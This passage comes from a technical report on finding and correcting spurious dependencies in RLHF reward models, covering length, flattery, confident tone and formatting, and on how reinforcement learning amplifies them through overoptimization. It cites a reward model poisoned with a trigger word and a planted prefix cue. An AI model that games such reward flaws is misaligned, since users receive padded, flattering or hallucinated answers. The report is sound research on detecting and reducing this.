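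Other searches don't need a language model to suggest candidates. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for simple patterns in the text, such as length thresholds and the number of list items, that predict which response in a pair is the chosen one. On RewardBench 2, it recovered apologetic refusals in the safety questions and length in another subset without being told to look for them. In the subset that tests precise instruction-following, none of its 95 candidates survived. *UNMASK* notes that there may have been no superficial pattern, or that its patterns may have been unable to express the one that existed. This search used the benchmark's labels, so its results describe the data, not any particular reward model.

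That difference matters because some dependencies don't come from the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a response to a prompt and examined the highest and lowest scorers. It found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of language models. The differences appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models with the source and quantity of data controlled, so a search of the preference data could not have found them. Scoring the vocabulary is exhaustive only for responses one token long.

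### Writing a rubric that imitates the reward model

ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) describes a reward model with a complete marking scheme instead of separate properties. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, developed it at OpenAI. They give a rubric to a language-model judge and look for the rubric that makes the judge agree most closely with the reward model. The quantity to minimise is

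average over pairs of KL( reward model's preference probability, judge's preference probability given the rubric )

The KL divergence here compares the reward model's and the judge's probabilities for the same pair. If both give the first response an 80% chance of winning, the pair adds zero. If the reward model gives it 80% and the judge is undecided at 50%, the pair adds 0.19. If the judge instead confidently favors the second response, giving the first only a 20% chance, the pair adds 0.83.

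ARGO finds the rubric by using reinforcement learning to train a policy that only writes rubrics. This policy is separate from any policy later trained with the reward model. In each round, the policy writes several rubrics, the judge applies them to a set of pairs, and the program scores each rubric by the judge's agreement with the reward model. The program then updates the policy to make high-scoring rubrics more likely, and rewrites its instructions based on what worked and what didn't.

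Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models trained on two groups: Population A, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. For Population A, one of the best rubrics put relevance and concrete deliverables above accuracy. It described deliverables such as code, lists and steps as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and answering in a confident tone. The rubric for Population B emphasised following instructions exactly, avoiding invented details and keeping refusals short.

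The researchers warn that training on Population A's reward could make a model hallucinate more while confidently producing what users ask for. A list with separate indicators for accuracy and format might miss this sort of dependency, because the problem is how the reward model trades one off against the other. But the two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so differences in what they wanted don't fully explain the contrast between the rubrics.

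Another test used a reward model trained on people's comparisons of how web pages with the same content looked. The extracted rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography and less to usability. In one example, the reward model preferred the page with the better layout even though its buttons were broken. This is expected from a model trained on comparisons of appearance. The mistake is using its score to measure the whole page, and Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate signal for whether pages work.

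A rubric is a kind of surrogate, so its fidelity matters too. On held-out pairs from Population A, the judge's agreement reached about 76%. Rubrics trained on the users' own choices reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. The better figure still leaves about a quarter of the pairs unexplained, so the rubric could easily miss a dependency on something like triple spacing. Part of the agreement also comes from the judge, which would probably share many of the reward model's preferences without any rubric. A developer could measure this by running the judge with an empty rubric, then removing one criterion at a time from the full one.

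A single rubric per domain can also be too coarse, since good sales reports and good legal documents have little in common. The researchers say it is unclear how reliably a developer can edit a criterion to remove an unwanted preference and get a better policy as a result. They propose testing this by training policies against edited rubrics, but had not yet done so.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far depend on a language model or a set of rules to suggest properties. A sparse autoencoder gets its candidates from a neural network's own representation of the text. That representation is a long list of numbers, and a single number usually has no clear meaning. As in *IR³*, the autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few active features:

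1. It calculates an activation for each of many possible features.
2. It keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero.
3. It tries to reconstruct the original numbers from those that remain.

Training reduces the reconstruction error. Because only K features can be active, each tends to learn a recurring pattern in the data. A language model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

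Movva and colleagues applied this to human preference data. They represented each response as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and trained the autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair. They used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each pair. A second language model checked each feature's name by judging which response in a pair showed the named property, and they dropped names that didn't match the activations. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred.

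This revealed conflicts between public datasets. In LMArena, where users vote on anonymous chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, the strongest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets is training a reward model on contradictory signals about refusal.

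The features predicted choices with an average ROC-AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a conventional reward model, so they achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. Some of the gap may come from properties that embeddings represent badly. Movva and colleagues think embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so they removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objective answers. The effects are correlations with human choices, but the researchers note that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused those choices. A developer could study a reward model instead of the labellers by replacing the human labels with the reward model's scores.

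An autoencoder can also work inside the reward model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* did this early on with an existing model of 7 billion parameters, looking for the features most responsible for raising and lowering the reward. SARM goes further and makes the features part of the model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, discarded the later layers, and calculated the reward directly from the features:

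reward = sum over features of activation × weight

The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which up to 192 can be active for any one response. Because the formula is linear, each feature's SHAP contribution follows directly from its weight, and there is no separate surrogate to check for fidelity.

GPT-4o described one feature with a negative weight as harmful actions and advice, and one with a positive weight as ethical considerations. These descriptions need checking, because one of the three sample texts for "ethical considerations" was a stock closing line that invited the user to ask further questions. The positive weight may therefore partly reward polite endings. A developer could test this by adding the closing line to responses that have nothing to do with ethics.

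Zhang and colleagues showed that the features can control the score. When they changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety, scores rose for safe responses to safety prompts and barely changed for other responses. SARM also scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional 8-billion-parameter model, so its structure did not make it less accurate. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size reduced the benchmark score to 68.4.

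The main practical drawback is that the developer has to train a new reward model in this form. With 65,000 features, the developer also can't read every name, and some features activate too rarely to be named.

### Measuring parts of the network

The software library *reward-lens* uses the fact that a conventional reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final internal state. Each layer adds to that state through an attention part, which brings in information from other words, and an MLP, which processes the result. The score therefore splits exactly into one direct contribution from each attention part and each MLP, plus the contribution of the input and a constant.

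The library also shows how the preference between two responses develops from layer to layer. In one Skywork reward model, the difference in score typically did not reach half its final size until about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it reached half between 64% and 78% of the way through.

The direct contributions of a model's parts poorly predicted the effects of changing those parts. The paper compared the contributions with activation patching, which replaces one part's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one and measures how the score changes. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one pair about helpfulness, the last MLP made the largest direct contribution in Skywork, at 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30 points.

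The two measures differ because an early layer adds little to the score directly, but every later layer works from its output. A late layer may add a lot, yet other parts can compensate if its output changes. The comparison used only one pair for each of three kinds of preference, so the exact correlations are not very reliable. The result does not directly apply to SHAP on indicators, which uses different players and a different calculation. It does show that contributions can sum exactly to the score and still be a poor guide to the effect of an intervention.

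*reward-lens* also looks for directions in the internal state that represent concepts such as verbosity or agreement, and measures how the score changes when it shifts the state along them. For Skywork, all six directions raised the reward, including confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites. The directions may therefore share a general component that the model rewards. The agreement direction had the strongest effect, but in a separate test with two pairs of responses, Skywork heavily penalised sycophancy. A developer should test more responses to settle such a conflict.

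The library can split the reward among the features of a sparse autoencoder, but the paper lists this as a future experiment and reports no results from it.

### Running SHAP again with the new properties

Once a search finds a candidate, the developer can turn it into an indicator. A simple rule can detect triple spacing, while "accepts the user's premise" needs a definition and a language model to rate responses against it. For a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the activation on each response can serve as the indicator, but a rating based on the feature's written description is easier for people to check.

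Correlating each candidate with the first surrogate's errors is a quick way to choose among many, because a missing property should predict where the surrogate goes wrong. In the flattery example, flattery correlates at only 0.29 with the score, since quality accounts for most of the variation, but at 0.8 with the surrogate's errors. In practice the errors will also reflect noise and other missing properties, so the difference will be smaller. Reading the responses whose scores the surrogate underestimates most is also a quick way to find candidates.

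The developer then adds the new indicators, fits the surrogate again and repeats the SHAP analysis:

| | First analysis | After adding flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP of quality | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute SHAP of exclamation marks | 0.14 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP of flattery | not listed | 0.24 |
| R² | 0.95 | 1 |

The fall in the value for exclamation marks is as informative as the new value for flattery, because it shows that the first analysis credited the wrong indicator. With real ratings of flattery, exclamation marks would still get some of the credit because of measurement error.

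The second analysis should use responses that the search did not use. A search that tries 1,000 irrelevant candidates will find about 50 that pass a 5% significance test by chance, and retesting them on the same data will not rule them out. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by using half of each domain's examples to discover concepts and the other half to fit and test the regression.

New candidates often overlap with one another and with the old list. For example, ARGO's rubric for Population A has separate criteria for relevance, concrete deliverables and helpfulness. As with other correlated indicators, the developer can treat closely related criteria as one player, test the whole group by rewriting responses, and examine its members separately only if the group matters.

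## How can a problematic dependency be corrected before training?

A developer who decides that a dependency is harmful can change the preference data, the reward model, or the score that reinforcement learning receives. Deleting the indicator that SHAP flagged is the simplest option, but it often leaves much of the dependency in place because other properties of a response carry the same information.

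### Why deleting the indicator can fail

Suppose that a developer builds a reward model from indicators, and that the scores it learns from follow this rule:

score = quality + 0.2 × length

The amount of detail has a correlation of 0.8 with length, and quality is independent of both. All three have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the developer deletes length, which had a weight of 0.2, and fits the model again, detail gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Length contributed 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance of the scores, and detail now contributes 0.16² = 0.0256, so 64% of the variance due to length remains.

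Reinforcement learning would still make responses longer, because detailed responses tend to be long. The table gives the change in standard deviations under the best policy, assuming normal distributions and β = 0.1.

| Reward model | Weight on length | Weight on detail | Rise in length | Rise in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Fitted again without length | none | 0.16 | 1.28 | 1.6 |
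| Fitted with length, then length's term removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method in the last row works better because the length term captures the effect of length during fitting, and the developer removes that term only afterwards. But this requires length to be a separate input. A reward model that reads text receives every word of the response, so the developer can't withhold the length from it.

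### Changing the preference data

A length bonus often starts in the preference data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count by Singhal and colleagues in which labellers chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets. The length gap varies by dataset. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open language model, found that chosen responses were on average 69% longer than rejected ones in Arena Human Preference, 18% longer in HelpSteer3 and 8% longer in HH-RLHF.

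A developer can rebalance preference data that favors longer responses by giving less weight to pairs in which the longer response won. If it won 60 pairs out of 100, a weight of 2/3 on each of those pairs brings their total weight to 40, equal to that of the other 40 pairs.

This simple reweighting can teach the reward model to penalise length even when labellers didn't. Suppose labellers cared only about quality, and longer responses won more often because they were better. The weights multiply the odds that the longer response wins by 2/3 at every level of quality, so the reward model learns to deduct log(1.5) = 0.41 points from the longer response.

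Among pairs with the same difference in quality, the property should instead not predict which response is preferred, and a developer can arrange this by adding rewritten pairs. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, uses rewritten pairs to vary style separately from correctness. Each set starts with a correct and an incorrect response, both detailed and formatted with Markdown. A language model rewrote each response in two plainer styles, one detailed and one short. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine pairs. The correct response has the more elaborate style in three of them (the Easy split), the same style in three (Normal) and the plainer style in three (Hard).

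RM-Bench uses these pairs for testing, but the same design would work for training data. It takes four rewrites per original pair. At the price Reber and colleagues paid to rewrite film reviews, 25,000 pairs would cost about $120 if the responses were about as long as the reviews. The developer would also have to check that rewriting had not changed which response was better.

Carefully selecting pairs from a very large pool takes more resources. According to Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected 26 million pairs from 40 million. The resulting reward models were the most robust to length and formatting on RM-Bench.

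Wang and colleagues themselves kept the existing pairs and changed only their weights, a method they call patterning:

1. Train a reward model on the original data.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of its weights. Across these versions, measure how the loss on each training pair varies with the loss on each RM-Bench split. This covariance estimates how giving the pair more influence would change performance on the split.
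3. Choose a target, in this case better performance on Hard and worse performance on Easy.
4. Calculate the pair weights that should produce this change, and train again with them.

Removing the style bonus should reduce accuracy on Easy, because the bonus helps there. The table gives the percentage of pairs that a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B ranked correctly.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
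|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Weights aimed at the three splits | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Weights aimed at the three splits in each of five subject areas | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

The original model did worse than chance on Hard, so style often outweighed correctness. The first set of weights raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on Hard and lowered it by 14.0 on Easy. Accuracy on Normal best measures how well the model judges content, because both responses have the same style, and it fell by 1.5 points. The correction made the model less dependent on style but did not improve how well it judges content. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test.

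The first set of weights also caused accuracy to collapse on safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. Because each weight belongs to one training pair, Wang and colleagues could trace most of the damage to a small class of pairs, and an ablation confirmed this. They then set separate targets for each subject area, which produced the results in the last row of the table. The weights also reduced the bias in the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 without recalculation, and worked partially on Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could therefore calculate them on a small model and reuse them on a larger one.

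### Separating the property inside the reward model

ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The developer trains both, then discards the length output before reinforcement learning. This is the text-model version of the last row in the first table, and it requires the developer to name the unwanted property in advance.

A more recent method, CausalRM, tries to avoid that requirement. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the language model's internal summary of a response into two parts. A part with 128 numbers determines the reward, and a part with 512 numbers is meant to hold everything irrelevant. Several pressures act during training:

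- The first part must predict which response the labeller chose, while a penalty limits how much information it can hold.
- A second predictor, the adversary, tries to guess the choice from the other part. The network learns to make it fail.
- The two parts together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original summary.

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with ODIN and with MMD, a method that penalises the reward model during training for treating specified groups, such as short and long responses, differently. They grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and calculated the average reward for each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for MMD and 0.12 for ODIN. Longer solutions may come from harder problems, so similar averages across the groups don't prove that the model ignores length among solutions to the same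 problem.

They also added a misleading cue to HH-RLHF by putting the words "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, then trained reward models on the altered data. When only one response in a pair had the prefix, it was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test data, the prefix appeared on 30% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses, so it was uninformative.

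| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar data | Mathematics, new data | Planted prefix, familiar data | Planted prefix, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

CausalRM did best even though neither length nor the prefix had been specified in advance. It also remained sensitive to correctness. When Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one, CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model. Training CausalRM took 6.5 hours, versus 6.2 for the standard model on the same hardware.

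These results are better than the training method would suggest. The adversary removes from the discarded part anything that predicts the labeller's choice, and the planted prefix predicts it very well, so the prefix could end up in the part that sets the reward. Yang and colleagues prove that their approach can identify the right factors if irrelevant properties don't affect the reward and the data come from environments in which those properties vary. A single dataset from labellers who like long answers satisfies neither condition. A developer should test CausalRM on the dependency in question before trusting the separation.

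### Changing internal features without retraining

Developers who can't retrain a reward model can alter its internal activity while it scores a response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) does this using sparse autoencoder features. The researchers first edited pairs of responses in ways that should not affect which one is better, and kept the edits that reversed the reward model's choice. One edit paraphrased both responses. Another added a warning to the better response and a line praising the worse one as helpful and safe.

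One of the reversed examples is the conversation about getting drunk that Oprea and Bâra analysed. The paraphrase still recommended deep breathing and mindfulness, but a reward model now preferred the response that expressed gladness that the user enjoyed alcohol. Oprea and Bâra had trained a different model, so this result doesn't refute their reading, but it shows that the contributions of a few words reveal little about how stable a preference is.

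The paper tests two corrections. Feature steering finds the features that the changes activate most and suppresses them in every response. Residual correction leaves the model's activity alone and adds an adjustment to the score:

corrected score = original score + weighted sum of the features

The weights are trained on altered pairs, where the adjustment should restore the right order, and on ordinary pairs, where it should stay near zero. The table gives results for two Skywork reward models on HH-RLHF.

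| Model and change | Reversed pairs restored by steering | RewardBench 2 after steering | Reversed pairs restored by residual correction | RewardBench 2 after residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, paraphrase | 29.5% | 81.4 | 20.5% | 87.1 |
| Llama 8B, added phrases | 25.2% | 81.3 | 81.3% | 86.4 |
| Qwen 4B, paraphrase | 44.0% | 59.6 | 33.3% | 83.0 |
| Qwen 4B, added phrases | 60.5% | 57.9 | 95.2% | 82.6 |

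Before correction, the two models scored 87.0 and 83.0 on RewardBench 2. Steering therefore seriously damaged the Qwen model, while residual correction did almost no damage. Steering also reversed 14% to 25% of the ordinary pairs that the models had ranked correctly, compared with 4% to 7% for residual correction. Neither method worked well on paraphrases, whose effects are spread over many words. Steering was much better in one case, a model deliberately poisoned to reverse its choices on HH-RLHF whenever a trigger word appeared. It restored 95% of pairs, while residual correction restored only 21%.

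The added phrases are a questionable test because a false warning does make an answer worse, and a person might also prefer the response without one.

Formatting seems easier to suppress. *SteerRM* (2026) finds that formatting cues are concentrated in features in a reward model's early layers, and it switches those features off using autoencoders published by other researchers. Wang and colleagues quote its main result on a Llama-based reward model as a gain of 10.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard split and a loss of 5.5 on Easy. This is close to what patterning achieved with its finer targets, but SteerRM requires no training.

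### Subtracting the effect from the score

Another correction that needs no retraining treats the bias as a separate term. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) assumes that

observed score = calibrated score + bias(length)

One method estimates how much of the difference between two scores comes from the bias and subtracts that amount. ArmoRM's deduction for verbosity follows the same principle. The correction takes little compute, but its accuracy depends on the estimate.

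An estimate of the length bonus from ordinary responses can be too large. Suppose the true bonus is 0.2 points per standard deviation of length, and longer responses also tend to be slightly better, which adds another 0.1 points. The average score then rises by 0.3 points per standard deviation, and subtracting all of it turns the bonus of 0.2 into a penalty of 0.1. The double rewrites of Reber and colleagues give a better estimate.

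Subtracting a straight line can also leave part of the dependency in place if the effect of length is not linear. Suppose the length bonus grows by 0.2 per standard deviation until a response is one standard deviation longer than average, then stays constant. The best straight line through this relation has a slope of 0.168. After the developer subtracts it, the correlation between score and length is zero, but the score still rises by 0.032 per standard deviation for most responses and falls by 0.168 per standard deviation for the longest 16%. A dependence plot would show the bend before the correction, so the developer could subtract a curve instead.

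### Adding a length penalty during reinforcement learning

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a length penalty from its scores during reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues did this in the last stage of training Rufus-Air, after responses had grown longer in earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. They used an open Skywork reward model and penalized only overlong responses with a positive score, by an amount that grew linearly with length.

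After this stage, the model's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The description of this stage includes no run without the penalty, so we can conclude that a penalty is compatible with good results but not that it caused the gains.

The penalty applies only to positive scores, but a reward model's zero is arbitrary. The same Skywork model gave chosen responses an average score of −4.2 in HH-RLHF and 17.1 in Arena Human Preference. If all of the policy's responses to a prompt score below zero, the penalty does nothing, however long they are. A penalty that ignored the sign of the score would avoid this.

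Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did compare runs with and without a penalty. They trained a small Llama model with

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

and set λ to 0, 4 or 8. The penalty shortened the responses as intended. But it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

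Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Part of the change may be mechanical, since hedges add length and a policy that must be brief will drop them. The penalty was also severe. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 4-point lead means that 98% of labellers prefer a response. With λ = 4, a response 100 tokens longer than another needed a lead that large to break even. A milder penalty might do less harm.

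### Overcorrection

A correction goes too far when it removes the useful part of a property along with the harmful part.

In the earlier case, padding a short answer added 0.15 points and adding relevant facts added 0.3, and both longer versions were the same length. The table shows the reward model's predictions of how often people will prefer each longer version to the short one, after different deductions for the extra length.

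| Deduction | Predicted preference for the padded version | Predicted preference for the informative version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 57% |
| 0.15 points | 50% | 54% |
| 0.3 points | 46% | 50% |
| People's actual choices | 40% | 57% |

Without a correction, the reward model correctly predicts the human preference about facts but not the one about padding. Increasing the deduction for length improves the prediction about padding but worsens the one about facts. No length deduction can get both right, because the two versions are equally long. The developer needs an indicator of padding itself, such as the share of sentences that repeat earlier content. Deducting about 0.55 points from the padded version alone would match both human preferences.

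Lamparth and colleagues use "overcorrection" more narrowly, for a correction that lowers true quality without changing any other unwanted property. If another unwanted property changes and true quality doesn't improve, they call it bias substitution. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a success from either failure, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set. Two corrected models can look identical on the test set and still favour different responses once a policy is optimised for high rewards. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with the evidence needed to rule out both failures.

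### Checking the corrected model

The first check is to fit a new surrogate to the corrected scores and repeat the SHAP analysis with the same background data. This analysis should use responses that were not used to estimate the correction. If a developer fits a linear effect of length to a dataset and subtracts it, the weight on length in that dataset is zero by construction, so a zero weight there doesn't show that the correction worked.

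Retraining can also change the scale of the scores. If every score halves, mean absolute SHAP for length halves too, but the length bonus is as strong as before if the developer also halves β. A better check is to compare length's contribution with quality's, or with the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt.

Next, the developer should measure accuracy on held-out pairs, separately for pairs in which the better response is longer, about equally long, or shorter. A successful correction should raise accuracy when the better response is shorter and leave it unchanged when the lengths are about equal. Overall accuracy on the original labels may fall slightly even after a good correction, because some labellers chose responses for their length. Detecting small changes requires many pairs. If the old and new models rank about 10% of pairs differently, it takes about 4,000 pairs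 for a difference of one percentage point to be twice its standard error.

The developer can't tell from accuracy whether a correlated indicator has taken over the effect, so they also have to compare the SHAP values of all the indicators before and after the correction. In the opening example, deleting length raises the mean absolute SHAP value of detail from 0 to 0.13. In a new surrogate that included both indicators, length would correctly have a SHAP value of zero because the refitted model no longer uses it, so someone who looked only at length would miss the remaining effect.

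A selection test can catch an incomplete correction before training, because best-of-n sampling doesn't require any. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a correction on responses from at least two different policies, selected by best-of-n sampling or produced under reinforcement learning, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. In the opening example, the highest-scoring of 16 responses is on average 0.35 standard deviations longer than a typical response under the original reward, 0.22 longer after the developer deletes length, and no longer than typical after a complete correction. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.03, so the test would easily distinguish the three rewards.

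If the reward now depends on detail instead of length, correcting for detail alone may shift the dependency to a third property. The developer can instead estimate and correct the effects of the related properties together, as long as they keep the part of each that people value. Lamparth and colleagues warn that developers who correct several properties at once must still test the responses that the new reward selects.

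## Does a check before training predict what reinforcement learning will amplify?

A developer can often tell before training whether reinforcement learning will increase or decrease a property, but the size of the property's SHAP value poorly predicts how much it will change. This is because SHAP describes the responses that the policy writes now, while reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring responses, even if they are rare.

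### Why the largest attribution need not mark the greatest danger

How far the best policy shifts a property depends on the property's slope (the points the reward model adds per unit), the strength of the KL penalty, β, and how much room the policy has to change the property. Mean absolute SHAP reflects only the slope and how much the property currently varies. In the length example, mean absolute SHAP was about 0.80 for quality and 0.16 for length, yet length rose by 2 standard deviations and quality by only 1.9, because quality had a ceiling.

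If all indicators were independent and normally distributed, had linear effects and could change without limit, ranking them by mean absolute SHAP would also rank them by movement. Rare properties break this link, just as ceilings do. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that two features of a response each add a fixed number of points:

| Feature | Points added | Share of responses before training | Mean absolute SHAP | Share after training |
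|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening compliment | 0.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 60% |
| Bulleted list | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 73% |

The compliment's mean absolute SHAP value is a fifth of the list's, but the share of responses containing a compliment rises from 1% to more than half. The odds of a response containing one rise by a factor of about 148, compared with 2.7 for the list.

The analysis could miss an even rarer compliment. If only one response in 10,000 opened with a compliment, a sample of 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of containing none, and every SHAP value for compliments would then be zero. After training, the compliment would appear in only 1.5% of responses with β = 0.1, but in 69% with β = 0.05.

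The formula for the best policy gives a better forecast than the SHAP ranking. The developer weights each sampled response by exp(reward/β) and recalculates the average of every indicator. This accounts for ceilings, rarity and correlations if the sample contains the relevant responses. But the method becomes unreliable when β is small. With β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the forecast may depend on only one or two responses per prompt.

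### Surrogates outside their data

A surrogate made of decision trees also cannot capture the effect of length beyond its largest length threshold. Each tree gives the same prediction for every response that reaches the same leaf, so making a response longer past that threshold does not change the prediction.

In the length example, the starting responses averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, so about 1% of them exceeded 316 words. A tree with its last split at 316 words would give a 320-word response and a 600-word response the same length bonus, about 0.53 points, but the reward model would give the 600-word response 1.6 points. Training raises the share of responses over 316 words to 37% with β = 0.1 and to 95% with β = 0.05.

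High fidelity on held-out responses does not rule this out, because those responses come from the same range as the ones used for fitting. A linear surrogate has the opposite problem, since it predicts a bonus that keeps growing even if the reward model stops rewarding extra length at 400 words. The safest remedy is to query the reward model itself, for example by padding the same answers to 300, 400, 600 and 800 words and plotting the scores.

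### How true quality changes under pressure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens when a policy optimises a learned reward too hard. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which first rose and later fell.

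Two formulas fitted the results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as constants for a given proxy, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Under the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to its starting level when d reaches 2.7 times that value. A developer who trains past the peak can therefore lose the entire gain.

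Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Overoptimisation as a whole is therefore fairly predictable. But the formulas don't identify which property makes the gold score fall, and fitting them requires a gold score, which developers normally lack.

An analysis of the starting responses may not predict the fall in true quality. If the proxy were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would keep rising on average as proxy reward rose, though by a smaller amount. Gao and colleagues point out that the observed fall therefore requires a different kind of noise or another mechanism. For example, the relation between the proxy and true quality may change as the policy moves away from its starting point, and SHAP values from the starting responses would not reveal that change.

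A recent successor adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Increasing K beyond about log M brings a risk of overoptimisation without the prospect of much further gain. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square-root law explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that result hardly separates the two, although the larger proxies favoured the square root when the labels contained no noise.

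If we ignore the constants, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%, so collecting more data of the same kind is a slow way to improve a poor reward model. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled responses. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as future work.

A KL budget also gives little protection against a particular dependency. Shifting a normally distributed property by s standard deviations uses s²/2 units of KL divergence, so lengthening responses by 2 standard deviations uses only 2 units. In the length example with the ceiling on quality, the whole change uses about 5.8 units. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6, so the policy could stay well within a budget of that size and still produce much longer responses.

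A tight KL budget may even make a policy rely more on simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It found that smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

### How much of the gain was length?

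The best-known measurements of length's contribution to reward gains come from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO against learned reward models in three settings. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

| Setting | Correlation between reward and length | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
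|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions answered at length) | 0.72 | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 0.67 | 59 | 94 | 27% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 0.55 | 203 | 257 | 53% |

The three settings suggest that a check before training can predict what reinforcement learning will amplify. Where the reward model's scores correlated more strongly with length, responses grew by a larger percentage and less of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Stack responses had little room to grow because they started near the length limit.

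The effect of the KL penalty was much less predictable. For the best policy, tripling the penalty should cut the shift in length to a third. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it, the average WebGPT response fell from 230 tokens to 120, a larger reduction than the formula implies. The average fell only from 257 to 250 on Stack, and it rose slightly on RLCD, from 94 to 97.

Other studies also find that real training departs from the formula. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the actual change depends on the model's capacity, the optimisation procedure and how the reward varies across responses. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of the Pythia language model with an objective that does not refer to the starting policy. At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion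 models did not immediately collapse. A forecast for one model may therefore fail for another, even a larger or smaller version of the same model.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

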